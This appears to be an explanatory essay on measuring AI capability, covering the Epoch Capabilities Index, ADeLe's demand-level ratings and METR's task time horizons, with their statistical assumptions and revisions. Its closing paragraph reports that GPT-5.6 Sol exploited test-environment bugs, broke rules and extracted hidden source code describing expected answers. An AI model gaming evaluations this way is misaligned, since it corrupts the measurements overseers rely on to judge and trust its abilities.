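A logistic curve only approximates how accuracy on a whole benchmark rises with ability. On an even mix of items with difficulties of 0 and 4, a slope of about 0.5 fits well for abilities between 0 and 4. A model with ability 8 would score 99%, but the fitted curve would put its ability at about 11. Results on harder benchmarks can correct this error, but only if the model has been tested on them.

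The paper set the scale's zero and unit by giving WinoGrande, an older common-sense test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A score has no meaning on its own, but Epoch converts it into expected benchmark results. For example, in Epoch's data, GPT-5 mini at its "medium" setting had an index score of 142, and it scored 78% on a mock version of AIME and 19% on FrontierMath.

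In November 2026, Epoch replaced the original least-squares fit with a Bayesian one. According to Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, this gives better-justified uncertainty estimates. The new fit produces a range of plausible values for each model and the probability that one model is more capable than another. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1.

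### The frontier from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5.2

On the paper's original scale, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 had a capability of 1.60, GPT-4o had 1.77, o1 had 2.28 and GPT-5 had 2.65. GPT-4's 1.60 converts to between 119 and 125 on the index, depending on which of two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is assigned 130. GPT-5 reached 150 in August 2025. According to Bogaart and colleagues, Astra held the record at 169 until 9 November 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174.

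Ho and colleagues found that the frontier had risen by about 0.55 units a year on the original scale. When they fitted a trend line that could change slope once, the best fit changed slope in April 2024, several months before the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The slope rose 95%, from 0.352 units a year to 0.689.

Their own simulations give reason to treat this bend cautiously. When they generated artificial results for models that improved at a constant rate, the procedure still detected an acceleration in 38% of cases on average, and in 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the period covered. The acceleration in the real data also fell just short of the doubling they were looking for. Ho and colleagues point to a similar speed-up in the length of tasks that models can complete, but the two measures cover many of the same models and are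 closely correlated.

Scores since the paper's publication are better evidence because they weren't used in the original fit. Over the 15 months from GPT-5 to Fable 5.2, the frontier would have risen about 10 to 13 index points at the rate from before the bend, and about 20 to 25 at the rate after it. It actually rose 24 points, which supports the faster rate, though not the exact date of the change. Fable 5.2 scored higher than the earlier trend for reasoning models predicted, but Bogaart and colleagues caution that its score is a single data point.

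### How other models and tests can move a score

When an index is estimated from many models' results, each model's score depends partly on the results of the others. Epoch AI acknowledges that a model's score may shift slightly when new results are added for other models, even if its own data haven't changed. Forecasters need to know how much these shifts could alter the trend.

If every result followed the logistic formula, adding models would only make the estimates more precise. Ability cancels out of the comparison between two items, as the example with items A and B showed, so weak and strong models would give the same gap in difficulty. But models have different strengths, so adding them can also shift the estimates. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can work out where a photograph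 was taken. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench.

Such differences can change the ability estimates of other models. Suppose that a new model, F, joins the five in the example above and scores 88% on the easy benchmark and 27% on the hard one. Its scores suggest that the hard benchmark is three units harder than the easy one, while model C's suggest two. If the fitted difference is 2.5 units, models D and E each gain half a unit even though their benchmark scores haven't changed. The next table shows the results on an index that fixes model A at 130 and model E at 150.

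| Model | Index before adding F | Index after adding F |
|---|---|---|
| A | 130 | 130 |
| B | 136.7 | 135.7 |
| D | 143.3 | 144.3 |
| E | 150 | 150 |

The estimated gap between B and D grows from 6.7 points to 8.6. If F did so well on the easy benchmark only because it had trained on similar questions, the new estimate is less accurate than the old one. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can optimise models for particular benchmarks, and sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively.

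Real scores have also changed, as when Epoch's score for Astra rose from 167 in September 2026 to 169 by November. The change of method may explain part of the rise, since Bogaart and colleagues report that it moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about 1 point on average. New results for Astra or other models may explain the rest.

The choice of tests can reverse a trend. Amber-6.7B became less truthful during training, and its accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, fell. But when Hofmann and colleagues estimated a single ability scale from all six of their benchmarks, the model's estimated ability rose. The scale hid the decline because it gave most weight to the TruthfulQA items on which generally stronger models did better. Hofmann and colleagues therefore used a separate scale for each benchmark. A score that rises steadily during training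 isn't necessarily more accurate than one that fluctuates or falls.

Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves gives its questions roughly double the weight, even though the split adds no new results. An item-level scale would avoid this problem, but it could still give too much weight to groups of similar models, which is why Hofmann and colleagues left fine-tuned and merged models out of their fit. Epoch AI's selection of models has another drawback for a curve against model size. It prioritizes frontier models, and Epoch AI describes its coverage of smaller ones as spottier.

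Technical choices especially affect the strongest models. The Bayesian fit can't handle a score of exactly 100%, so Epoch replaces it with 99.9%. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.21, a score of 99.9% corresponds to a capability 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while a score of 99% corresponds to only 22 points above. The model's results on other benchmarks and the fit's allowance for noise reduce the effect on its final score. Still, Tim H (2026) argues in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that this choice affects the index.

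### Keeping the scale stable

Epoch's anchors prevent the whole scale from drifting. In *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch AI planned to keep Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 as it added benchmarks, although it has said it may revisit these values. The anchors fix only those two models' scores, so other scores can still move, as models B and D show. The frontier is now further above GPT-5 than GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If new data increased the estimated gap between the two anchors by 10% and left the distance from GPT-5 to Fable 5.2 unchanged on the raw scale, Fable 5.2's score would fall by about 2 index points.

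Analysts can prevent old scores from changing at all by fixing the item or benchmark parameters after the first fit, but this also preserves any early errors, which can be large for hard tests. Ho and colleagues think their fit overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because few models have done well on them yet. If those difficulty estimates stayed fixed, later models that did well on the benchmarks would get ability scores that are too high.

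Epoch instead re-estimates everything as new results arrive. This can correct such errors, but a forecaster should therefore take all the scores in a series from the same version of the index. Someone who compared GPT-5 or Astra in an old version with Fable 5.2 in a new one could mistake a revision for progress.

Another reply is that the results hardly depend on the details. Ho and colleagues got very similar results when they changed the minimum number of benchmarks a model needed for inclusion, and switching to a Bayesian fit didn't notably change any frontier model's score. The order of the leading models also broadly matches users' experience. But a forecast depends on the distances between models, which can change even when the order doesn't. In the example, adding model F left the order of A, B, D and E unchanged but widened the gap between B and D by more than a quarter. A more relevant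 check is to leave out groups of benchmarks or models, refit the scale, and see whether the slope of the trend stays about the same.

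## Ability scales based on what each item demands

An analyst can also judge an item's difficulty from its content, without testing other models on it. Zhou and colleagues built a system that does this, called ADeLe (for annotated demand levels), and published it as a preprint in March 2025 and in *Nature* in April 2026. A language model rates every item on 18 scales of demand, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of natural sciences. Zhou and colleagues estimate a model's abilities using only these ratings and that model's own results. They therefore call the scales absolute, and they claim that the scales don't saturate.

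Zhou and colleagues fixed the 18 scales in advance instead of extracting them from test results. Other researchers had used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying abilities that could explain many models' scores. One such study found three abilities, and another soon afterwards found only one. Zhou and colleagues think the two studies disagreed because they sampled different models. The *ADELE technical blog* argues for starting with a moderate number of predefined capabilities, on the premise that all cognitive tasks have something in common. Zhou and colleagues expect to extend the list.

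### Rating the items

Eleven of the scales cover cognitive capabilities, including attention, verbal comprehension, abstraction, identifying relevant information, modelling other minds, and logical, quantitative and spatial reasoning. Five more cover knowledge of the natural, social, formal and applied sciences and of everyday facts. The last two are atypicality, which measures how unlikely the item is to already appear in books or online, and volume, which is based on how long a competent person would need to complete the item. Each item also has the unguessability rating described earlier.

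Each scale has a written rubric that describes the levels from 0 to 5+ and gives three example items per level. Level 0 means that the item doesn't require the capability, and 5+ covers level 5 and above. On the knowledge scales, the levels roughly follow the stages of education. Zhou and colleagues used education statistics and the way knowledge becomes more specialised at each stage to derive a rule of thumb that about one person in 10^(l−1) can answer a question at level l.

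| Level | Stage of education, for knowledge scales | People who would answer correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Elementary school | Nearly everyone |
| 2 | Middle school | 1 in 10 |
| 3 | High school | 1 in 100 |
| 4 | Undergraduate | 1 in 1,000 |
| 5 | Graduate | 1 in 10,000 |

They used the same rule as a guide when writing the other rubrics, so that level 4 in logic would be about as demanding as level 4 in chemistry. For example, they suggest level 4 in modelling other minds for the Sally-Anne test, which asks where Sally will look for her marble after Anne moves it while she is away. The same item has level 0 in quantitative reasoning.

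One of the annotated items in the paper is about a 58-year-old man and apparently comes from MedCalcBench, a set of medical calculations. It received these ratings:

| Level | Demands |
|---|---|
| 5 | Knowledge of applied sciences, which include medicine |
| 4 | Knowledge of natural sciences |
| 3 | Verbal comprehension, logical reasoning, atypicality |
| 2 | Attention, identifying relevant information, critical thinking, quantitative reasoning, knowledge of formal sciences, volume |
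| 1 | Verbal expression, knowing the limits of one's knowledge |
| 0 | Abstraction, modelling other minds, spatial reasoning, everyday knowledge, knowledge of social sciences |

Zhou and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to rate the items. For each scale, they gave it the rubric and the item and asked it to reason step by step before choosing a level. They did this for 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, which produced 289,944 ratings.

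To check the ratings, five of the paper's authors rated a sample of 900 items, 50 for each scale, with three people rating each item. They discussed any item on which their ratings differed by two levels or more, and otherwise took the majority rating. Zhou and colleagues then compared this consensus with GPT-4o's ratings, using an index that is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when their ratings vary as much as random ones. The index averaged 0.86 and was lowest for applied sciences, at 0.75. Among the human raters before discussion, it averaged 0.83.

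These figures are less impressive than they look, because two raters who differed by exactly one level on every item would still score 0.83 by the usual formula for this index. GPT-4o therefore seldom misjudges an item by several levels, but it may often be off by one. Random errors of this size partly average out over thousands of items, but a consistent bias does not. If an annotator rated every item half a level too high, every model's measured ability would rise by half a level. The scale therefore depends on the model that rates the items, though not on the other models that take the test.

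Zhou and colleagues also used language models to choose the items. They took benchmarks from 2024 papers and kept only those on which GPT-4-level models scored below 75%. They then removed items that GPT-4o flagged as subjective, ambiguous or having a wrong answer in the key. A reviewer checked 50 of the items flagged for a wrong answer, and agreed with the flag on 32%, rejected it on 6%, and couldn't decide about the rest, so the process probably removed some good items too.

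The ratings can show what a benchmark tests before any model has taken it. The Civil Service Examination benchmark is supposed to measure logical reasoning, but its items also demand a good deal of most other capabilities, so a low score could have many causes. TimeQA and TimeDial, two tests of reasoning about time, contain only a narrow range of demand levels. Scores on such benchmarks are prone to sudden jumps and saturation as a result.

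### From right and wrong answers to an ability

Most items make several demands at once, so a model that fails a chemistry question may have struggled with the logic rather than the chemistry. To reduce this ambiguity, Zhou and colleagues filter the items separately for each scale and level. For example, to measure success at level 3 of a scale, they use only items that demand level 3 on that scale and no more than level 3 on any other.

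The medical item above has its highest rating, 5, in applied sciences, so it counts only towards a model's ability in that area. Another item in the paper, about a Baron Todd, has its highest rating, 3, in attention, everyday knowledge and atypicality, so it counts towards all three. For natural sciences, 3,785 of the 16,108 items pass the filter.

Zhou and colleagues then calculate the share of items that the model gets right at each level and fit a falling logistic curve:

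P(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(s(d − m)))

Here d is the demand level, m is the level at which the model succeeds half the time, and s sets how steeply success falls. Each level has the same weight in the fit, unless it has fewer than 100 items. The fit also includes an artificial point with no success at level 20, to make sure that the curve falls. This point has as much weight as all the real results together.

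The model's ability is the area under the curve from level 0 upwards, which works out as

ability = ln(1 + exp(sm)) / s

If the curve starts close to 100%, the area is nearly equal to m. Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters has an ability of 4.3 in natural sciences. As on the earlier ability scales, a model with an ability of 4 has roughly even odds of getting a level 4 item right, but here this applies only if none of the item's other demands is higher. With s = 1, the same model would get about 73% right at level 3 and 27% at level 5.

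The area and the halfway point differ when a model often fails easy items. If m is 4 but the curve is flat, with s = 0.3, the model succeeds on only 77% of items at level 0. Its ability is then 4.9, although its halfway point is level 4. Zhou and colleagues prefer the area partly because it can't be negative. A very weak model with m = −1 and s = 1 gets an ability of 0.3, which suits a scale where zero means no demand.

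### What the profiles of 15 models show

Zhou and colleagues calculated all 18 abilities for 15 models. Six were OpenAI models, ranging from the old Babbage-002 to the reasoning model o1. Five were Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. The other four were Qwen models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, which DeepSeek had trained on the output of its much larger reasoning model R1, a method called distillation.

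The knowledge abilities mostly increased with model size, and were high for the very large models and lower for the small and distilled ones. Models trained to reason did better at logical and quantitative reasoning, identifying relevant information and modelling other minds. Even the distilled model with 7 billion parameters showed these gains.

Such profiles can distinguish models with nearly the same accuracy. On the full set of items, the distilled Qwen model with 14 billion parameters scored 69.8% and the largest Llama model scored 68.3%. The general pattern suggests that the smaller model's score depends more on reasoning and the larger one's more on knowledge. Someone choosing a model for legal research or logic puzzles would need to know about this difference, which average accuracy does not show.

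Whether reasoning training caused the gains is less certain. The 15 models don't include the Qwen models from before distillation, so the study doesn't compare the same model with and without the training. Zhou and colleagues also let the reasoning models write up to 16,384 tokens per answer but limited the others to 2,000, even though they prompted those models to work step by step too. Some of the difference may come from the higher limit. The result for modelling other minds is especially uncertain because it rests on only about 300 items.

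An item's level also predicts a model's success better on some scales than on others. The curves for attention and for knowing the limits of one's knowledge are steep, so models usually succeed at low levels and fail at high ones. The curves for social sciences are much flatter, so a model with an ability of 4 there will fail many items below level 4 and solve many above it.

### Predicting success on new items

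If the ratings capture what makes items hard, they should help predict which new items a model will solve. Zhou and colleagues tested this with random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. They trained a separate forest for each of the 15 models, using each item's ratings and whether that model had answered the item correctly.

They measured the predictions by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that the predictor gave a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen item that the model solved than to a randomly chosen item that it failed. A perfect predictor scores 1 and a coin flip scores 0.5. Using the model's average accuracy as the prediction also scores 0.5, because it gives every item the same probability.

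For comparison, they built one predictor from word embeddings, which represent the words of an item as lists of numbers, and another by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the items' text. They tested every predictor on new items from familiar tasks, on tasks left out of training, and on whole benchmarks left out of training. The table gives average AUROCs, weighted toward the more accurate models. The last three rows, from the supplement to the *Nature* version, use only some of the ratings.

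| Information used | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 ratings | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| Word embeddings | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |
| Text, with a trained Llama model | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| Six most informative ratings | 0.811 | 0.784 | 0.742 |
| All except atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.827 | 0.798 | 0.731 |
| Only atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.742 | 0.701 | 0.644 |

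On familiar tasks, the trained Llama model did as well as the ratings, although it took about 300 hours on a graphics processor while the random forest took four seconds on a laptop chip. The ratings had a clear advantage on new benchmarks, where the embeddings were no better than chance. The probabilities predicted from the ratings were also accurate, differing from the observed success rates on new benchmarks by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the trained Llama model.

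The predictions were less reliable for the strongest models. For o1, AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, compared with a drop from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues think this is because too few items were hard enough to make the reasoning models fail. They also expect better results from a set of items that covers more combinations of demands.

How unusual, how long and how guessable an item is have little to do with capability, yet these three ratings alone give a surprisingly high AUROC of 0.74 on familiar tasks. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that popular benchmarks mix such features with the abilities they are supposed to measure. The other 16 ratings alone predict almost as well as the full set, so the two groups must carry much of the same information.

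These results support the item ratings more directly than they support the ability scores, which the random forests don't use. To test the abilities themselves, Zhou and colleagues also tried a simple formula. For each demand, they subtract the item's level from the model's ability and put the difference into the standard logistic function, which gives a chance of success q. They then combine these chances, along with the chance of guessing correctly, in a generalised mean:

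predicted success = ((q₁^r + q₂^r + … + qₙ^r) / n)^(1/r)

The constant r determines how far a strength can make up for a weakness. With r = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average, so a strength can offset a weakness. As r approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which a single low value pulls down more. With a very negative r, the result is close to the lowest of the chances, however high the others are.

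Zhou and colleagues give the example of a model with four abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and an item with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. They predict failure because the second ability is well below the second demand. Taken separately, the four abilities give the model a 73, 12, 95 and 88% chance of success. If the lowest of these decides the outcome, the model has a 12% chance of solving the item. Their geometric mean is 52% and their ordinary average is 67%. The prediction of failure therefore depends on assuming that the other abilities can't compensate.

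Of the three values that Zhou and colleagues tested, r = 0.25 gave the highest AUROC, 0.757. The geometric mean scored 0.738 and the ordinary average 0.741, so the results are too close to show clearly how much abilities compensate for one another. In the example, r = 0.25 would give the model a 57% chance of success. All three did worse than the random forest on familiar tasks, so the 18 abilities don't capture all the information about a model that can be drawn from the item ratings.

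For a forecaster, the main limitation is that each prediction requires a model that has already taken the test. With the ratings, a forecaster can predict how a known model will do on a newly written benchmark, which isn't possible with the ability scales based on other models' results. But to predict how a future model will do, the forecaster would first have to predict its 18 abilities.

### How absolute the scale is

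Zhou and colleagues use the largest Llama model to show that the scale does not depend on the mix of items. The model answered 62% of the natural-science items correctly. If they repeated the 699 level-5 items 500 times, its accuracy would drop below 40%, but its ability would remain 4.3 because its success rate at each level would stay the same.

This shows that the number of items at each level doesn't matter. Different items with the same rating could still change the result, especially at the top, where 5+ includes everything from level 5 upwards. Suppose a model solves half the items at level 5 and a tenth of those that would be rated level 7 if the rubric went that far. If the top group contained only level-5 items, the model would solve 50% of them. If the group were half level-5 and half level-7 items, it would solve 30%. The fit places both groups at level 5, so it would give the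 same model a lower ability on the second test.

The scale has no upper limit in principle. The ability charts in the *Nature* supplement go up to 8, although no item is rated above 5+. Beyond level 5, the curve depends on the assumed logistic shape and on the artificial point at level 20. Zhou and colleagues consider it plausible that success would reach zero by level 20, but no result shows where it does.

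The table uses a simplified example to show how much this can matter. It gives the level at which a logistic curve reaches 50% if the curve passes through a known success rate at level 5 and falls to 1% at an assumed higher level.

| Success at level 5 | 1% at level 10 | 1% at level 15 | 1% at level 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 80% | 6.2 | 7.3 | 8.5 |
| 95% | 7.0 | 8.9 | 10.9 |

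The assumption doesn't affect the estimated ability of a model that succeeds half the time at level 5, but it can change the estimate by more than two levels for a model that succeeds 80% of the time there. In the real fit, the slope over levels 1 to 5 also helps determine the curve, but a strong model's success rate may hardly fall over that range. If a model answered everything correctly, the curve could drop anywhere between levels 5 and 20.

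The test can therefore saturate even if the scale can't. The best of the 15 models, o1, already solved 84% of the items, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they have very few good items at level 5 or above. They propose a second rubric that would divide the current 5+ items into levels from 5 to 10+, along with new items from harder benchmarks. They expect the abilities of older models to change little, since those models would fail nearly all the new items. That is reasonable for a model with an ability of 3, but an ability of 8 is extrapolated, so the new items would provide the first real evidence at that level and could change the estimate considerably.

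The filter makes results depend on the choice of items in another way, because it limits the level of the other demands but not how many of them reach that limit. Suppose a model has an independent 80% chance of meeting each demand at level 4, and must meet all of an item's demands to succeed. It would succeed on 80% of items where only logic is at level 4, but on only 33% of items where four other demands are also at level 4. Both kinds of item pass the filter for logic at level 4, so a test full of the second kind would make the model seem worse at logic. If abilities can compensate for one another, a model may also solve some logic items through its knowledge, which would make it seem better at logic.

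Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their filter makes the results depend on which demands tend to occur together in their collection. They defend it by pointing out that almost no items make only a single demand, so a stricter filter would discard most of the data. They also got nearly the same profiles from a smaller version of the collection, with 6,179 items. But they made that version by removing items very similar to others, so its demands probably occur together in much the same way. A collection built from different benchmarks would be a stronger test.

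On the spatial scale, the levels don't seem to track difficulty within this collection. Among items where no other demand was higher, success fell as the level rose on the other 17 scales but not on this one. Most benchmarks require no spatial reasoning, and those that do cover only a narrow range of levels. The procedure still assigns each model a spatial ability because the artificial point makes every fitted curve fall.

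Zhou and colleagues also intend the levels to form a ratio scale, like length, on which level 6 would be twice as demanding as level 3. They suggest that doubling the demand should halve the log-odds of success. This doesn't generally hold for the curves they fit, where the log-odds are s(m − d). For a model with m = 6, doubling the demand from level 2 to level 4 halves the log-odds, from 4s to 2s. But doubling it from 1 to 2 reduces them only from 5s to 4s, and doubling it from 3 to 6 reduces them from 3s to zero.

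Even the weaker claim that the steps are equal is unproven. GPT-4o assigns whole numbers by matching items to verbal descriptions, which establishes the order of the levels but not the distance between them. In their supplement, Zhou and colleagues mention the objection that any stretching or squeezing of the scale that preserves the order fits the results equally well. They respond by tying the levels to how rare success is among people, which would give each step a definite size. The spacing matters for their claim that ability grows more slowly in the largest models, because unequal steps could make steady growth appear to slow.

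### Comparing the levels with human results

The rule of one person in 10^(l−1) began as a rule of thumb, and the preprint doesn't test it against people's actual results. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) set out to test it in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*. The team, which includes several of ADeLe's creators, acknowledges that the original scales weren't compared with the human population as a whole.

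They collected questions for which the share of people who answered correctly is known. The questions came from the international school tests PISA and TIMSS, the cognitive test ICAR, the UK Biobank health study and a collection called ReliabilityBench. A language model rated the questions with the ADeLe rubrics. The researchers then defined a question's level by how few people in the world could answer it:

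L = −log_B(p)

Here p is the share of the world's population that would succeed, and B is the factor by which this share falls from one level to the next. The formula puts a question that everyone can answer at level 0, one level lower than the rule of thumb does. On a question four levels higher, one person in 10,000 would succeed if B is 10, and one in 625 if B is 5.

Romero and colleagues estimated B separately for each scale. The upper levels of a scale are harder for people than the original rule implies if B is greater than 10, and easier if it is less than 10. A model with an ability of 4 in logic might therefore rank very differently against people than a model with an ability of 4 in chemistry. After using these estimates to make the scales comparable, they found that current AI models rank higher relative to humans in knowledge than in the other capabilities.

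The shares for the world's population are estimates. School tests cover pupils of certain ages in certain countries, so the researchers gave a language model the question, a description of the people tested and their success rate, and asked it to predict the rate for the whole world. The prediction had to allow for differences in age, schooling, language and health, and for what people forget after school. To check this method, they had the model predict a full group's results from those of a subgroup. With the best prompts, the errors were small and the order of the questions stayed mostly the same. This check covers only people who took the tests, but the calibration also needs estimates for the many who never would.

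The upper levels are especially hard to check. If one person in 10,000 can answer a question, a test with 50,000 participants would include only about five who can. On a question with four options, people who guess are right a quarter of the time, so without a correction for guessing, the formula with B = 10 could never place the question above level 0.6. School tests can help calibrate the lower levels, but they contain few questions that almost nobody can answer, and the strongest models differ mainly at the upper levels.

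## Task length in human time as a scale

ADeLe's levels are hard to interpret because nobody knows whether the steps between them are equal. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, measures a task's difficulty in a more familiar unit, the time a skilled person needs to complete it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds with a stated probability, usually 50%.

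### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Picking out the shell script from four file names, one of the shortest tasks, takes a person 3 seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes 8 hours.

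The researchers timed skilled professionals on these tasks, in more than 800 attempts that took 2,529 hours in total. They defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. For 21 tasks they had no usable times and estimated the length themselves.

Each AI model then attempted each task about eight times. For every model, Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to its successes and failures:

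P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With h = 2 hours and β = 0.86, the model has an 80% chance of success on a 24-minute task, 50% on a two-hour task and 20% on a ten-hour task. This slope is typical, since Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

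The formula is the logistic model from item response theory, with ln h as the ability and ln t as the difficulty. But the difficulties come from human times instead of other AI models' results, and METR fits each AI model separately. A new model's results therefore can't change an older model's horizon, though they can change its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

The logarithm of the time a task takes humans accounts for about 83% of the variation in average success rates between tasks. After Kwa and colleagues allowed for length, models still tended to do unexpectedly well or badly on the same tasks, with an average correlation of 0.40, so some tasks are evidently harder for AI than their length suggests.

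### What the unit means

A horizon that grows from one hour to two has doubled, whether we count in minutes or days, but a rise from 130 to 150 on Epoch's index isn't a 15% increase in anything, because Epoch chose both numbers. Readers can also compare a horizon in minutes with familiar pieces of work.

Measuring ability in human time adds little information about which model is better. If all models have the same β, ranking them by horizon gives the same order as ranking them by the weighted share of tasks they solve. METR (March 2026) found that a common β predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than separate values did. The human times mainly determine how far apart the models are, which forecasters need to estimate a trend.

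In its January note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) explains that the horizon refers to the human labour a model can replace, and that models usually finish much faster than people. People often mistake the horizon for the length of time a model can work alone. A tester also cannot create a long task by bundling short ones. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a thousand separate one-hour maths problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times.

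A task's length in minutes also depends on whom METR times. On a small set of fixes to METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The AI models succeeded about as often as the contractors' times would predict, and less often than the maintainers' times would. So a two-hour horizon is closer to two hours of a new hire's work than of an experienced colleague's. If maintainers were faster by the same factor on every task, using their times would shorten all the horizons but leave the doubling time unchanged.

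### What a single dimension leaves out

A model's horizon varies widely between kinds of work. METR found similar horizons in mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer through its visual interface, partly because models perceive the screen poorly. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's pay and a model's success rate. Pay should roughly track the hours involved, and METR doesn't know why the correlation is missing.

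Tasks of the same length also differ in how messy they are. Kwa and colleagues checked their longer tasks for 16 features of real work, such as limited resources or the need to coordinate in real time. Each feature lowered the average success rate by about 8 percentage points. Their tasks averaged 3.2 features and none had more than 8, while they estimated that "write a good research paper" would have between 9 and 15. Success on tasks under an hour still rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025, for both the messier and the tidier tasks. Within the range they tested, messiness lowered the horizon but did not visibly slow its growth.

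Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is larger in real research and is growing. He cites data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, and reports that OpenAI's 80% horizon on such work grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Because he compares real work with extrapolations, some of the gap may come from the extrapolations rather than METR's measurements.

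The ADeLe Team objects that any single dimension has limited power to explain or predict success. Zhou and colleagues' results support this, because human time combined with atypicality and unguessability predicted success less accurately than the full set of ratings. But they used text questions, and task length may matter more in METR's multi-step tasks.

### The trend and its versions

The first version of Kwa and colleagues' paper, in March 2025, estimated that the frontier horizon doubled every 212 days. The current version estimates 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. The horizon was 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, and 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025.

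In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded the set to 228 tasks and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. The table compares doubling times from the two sets, with 95% intervals where METR gives them.

| Models released | Original 170 tasks | Expanded set of 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

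The doubling time since 2019 hardly changed, partly because METR kept its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The doubling time since 2023 is a fifth shorter on the expanded task set, although the models are mostly the same. The new tasks lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. A forecaster who compared the original doubling time of 165 days with the later 89 days could therefore mistake the effects of different tasks and a shorter period of data for a recent acceleration.

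In March 2026, METR corrected an error in the curve fit. The software had penalised large values of β, which made the curves too shallow and raised the 50% horizons of strong models. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier models.

This hardly changes the trend. The horizon doubled about 6.5 times between the first GPT-4, at 3.5 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, at 320 minutes. Taking the full 20% off the later figure would remove only a third of one doubling. Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the slope than in any one model's horizon, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts all the models' horizons in the same direction.

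That reasoning fails if the error grows with task length. The expanded set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR measured human times for only five of them. If its estimates for the others are too long, it has overstated recent horizons more than early ones and made progress look faster than it was.

### Where the scale runs out

Task length in minutes, like ADeLe's levels, has no upper limit, but none of METR's 228 tasks was longer than 30 hours. In a February progress report, METR (2026) called the set nearly saturated, and in May it added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

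Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon METR put at 11 hours 59 minutes, shows how much the analyst's choices matter near that limit. METR tried several reasonable changes to the analysis:

| Change | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Use only the tasks that METR keeps private | 40% lower for Opus 4.6 |
| Fit a different curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
| Correct for errors in the task lengths | About 30% lower for frontier models, but anywhere from 0 to 60% is possible |
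| Treat no task as longer than 8 hours | 10–15% lower for recent models |

The first change has such a large effect because Opus 4.6 did very well on a handful of public machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained the model on them. As for the third, METR estimates that 80% of individual human times fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. The tasks that appear longest are probably shorter than estimated, since they include those whose times happened to be greatly overestimated.

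In another test, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task under 15 minutes. Although its results were now strictly better, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled. The original curve had to be shallow to account for a few failures on very easy tasks, and a shallow curve falls slowly as tasks get longer. Removing those failures made the curve steeper, which raised it on shorter tasks and lowered it on longer ones.

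With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended even more on how METR scored cheating. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that the model had exploited bugs in the test environment or broken the rules more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. When METR counted such attempts as failures, the horizon was 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. When METR discarded them, the horizon was 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. The interval was so wide because several of the most informative long tasks had no data left. When METR counted the attempts as successes, the horizon was more than 270 hours. METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement.

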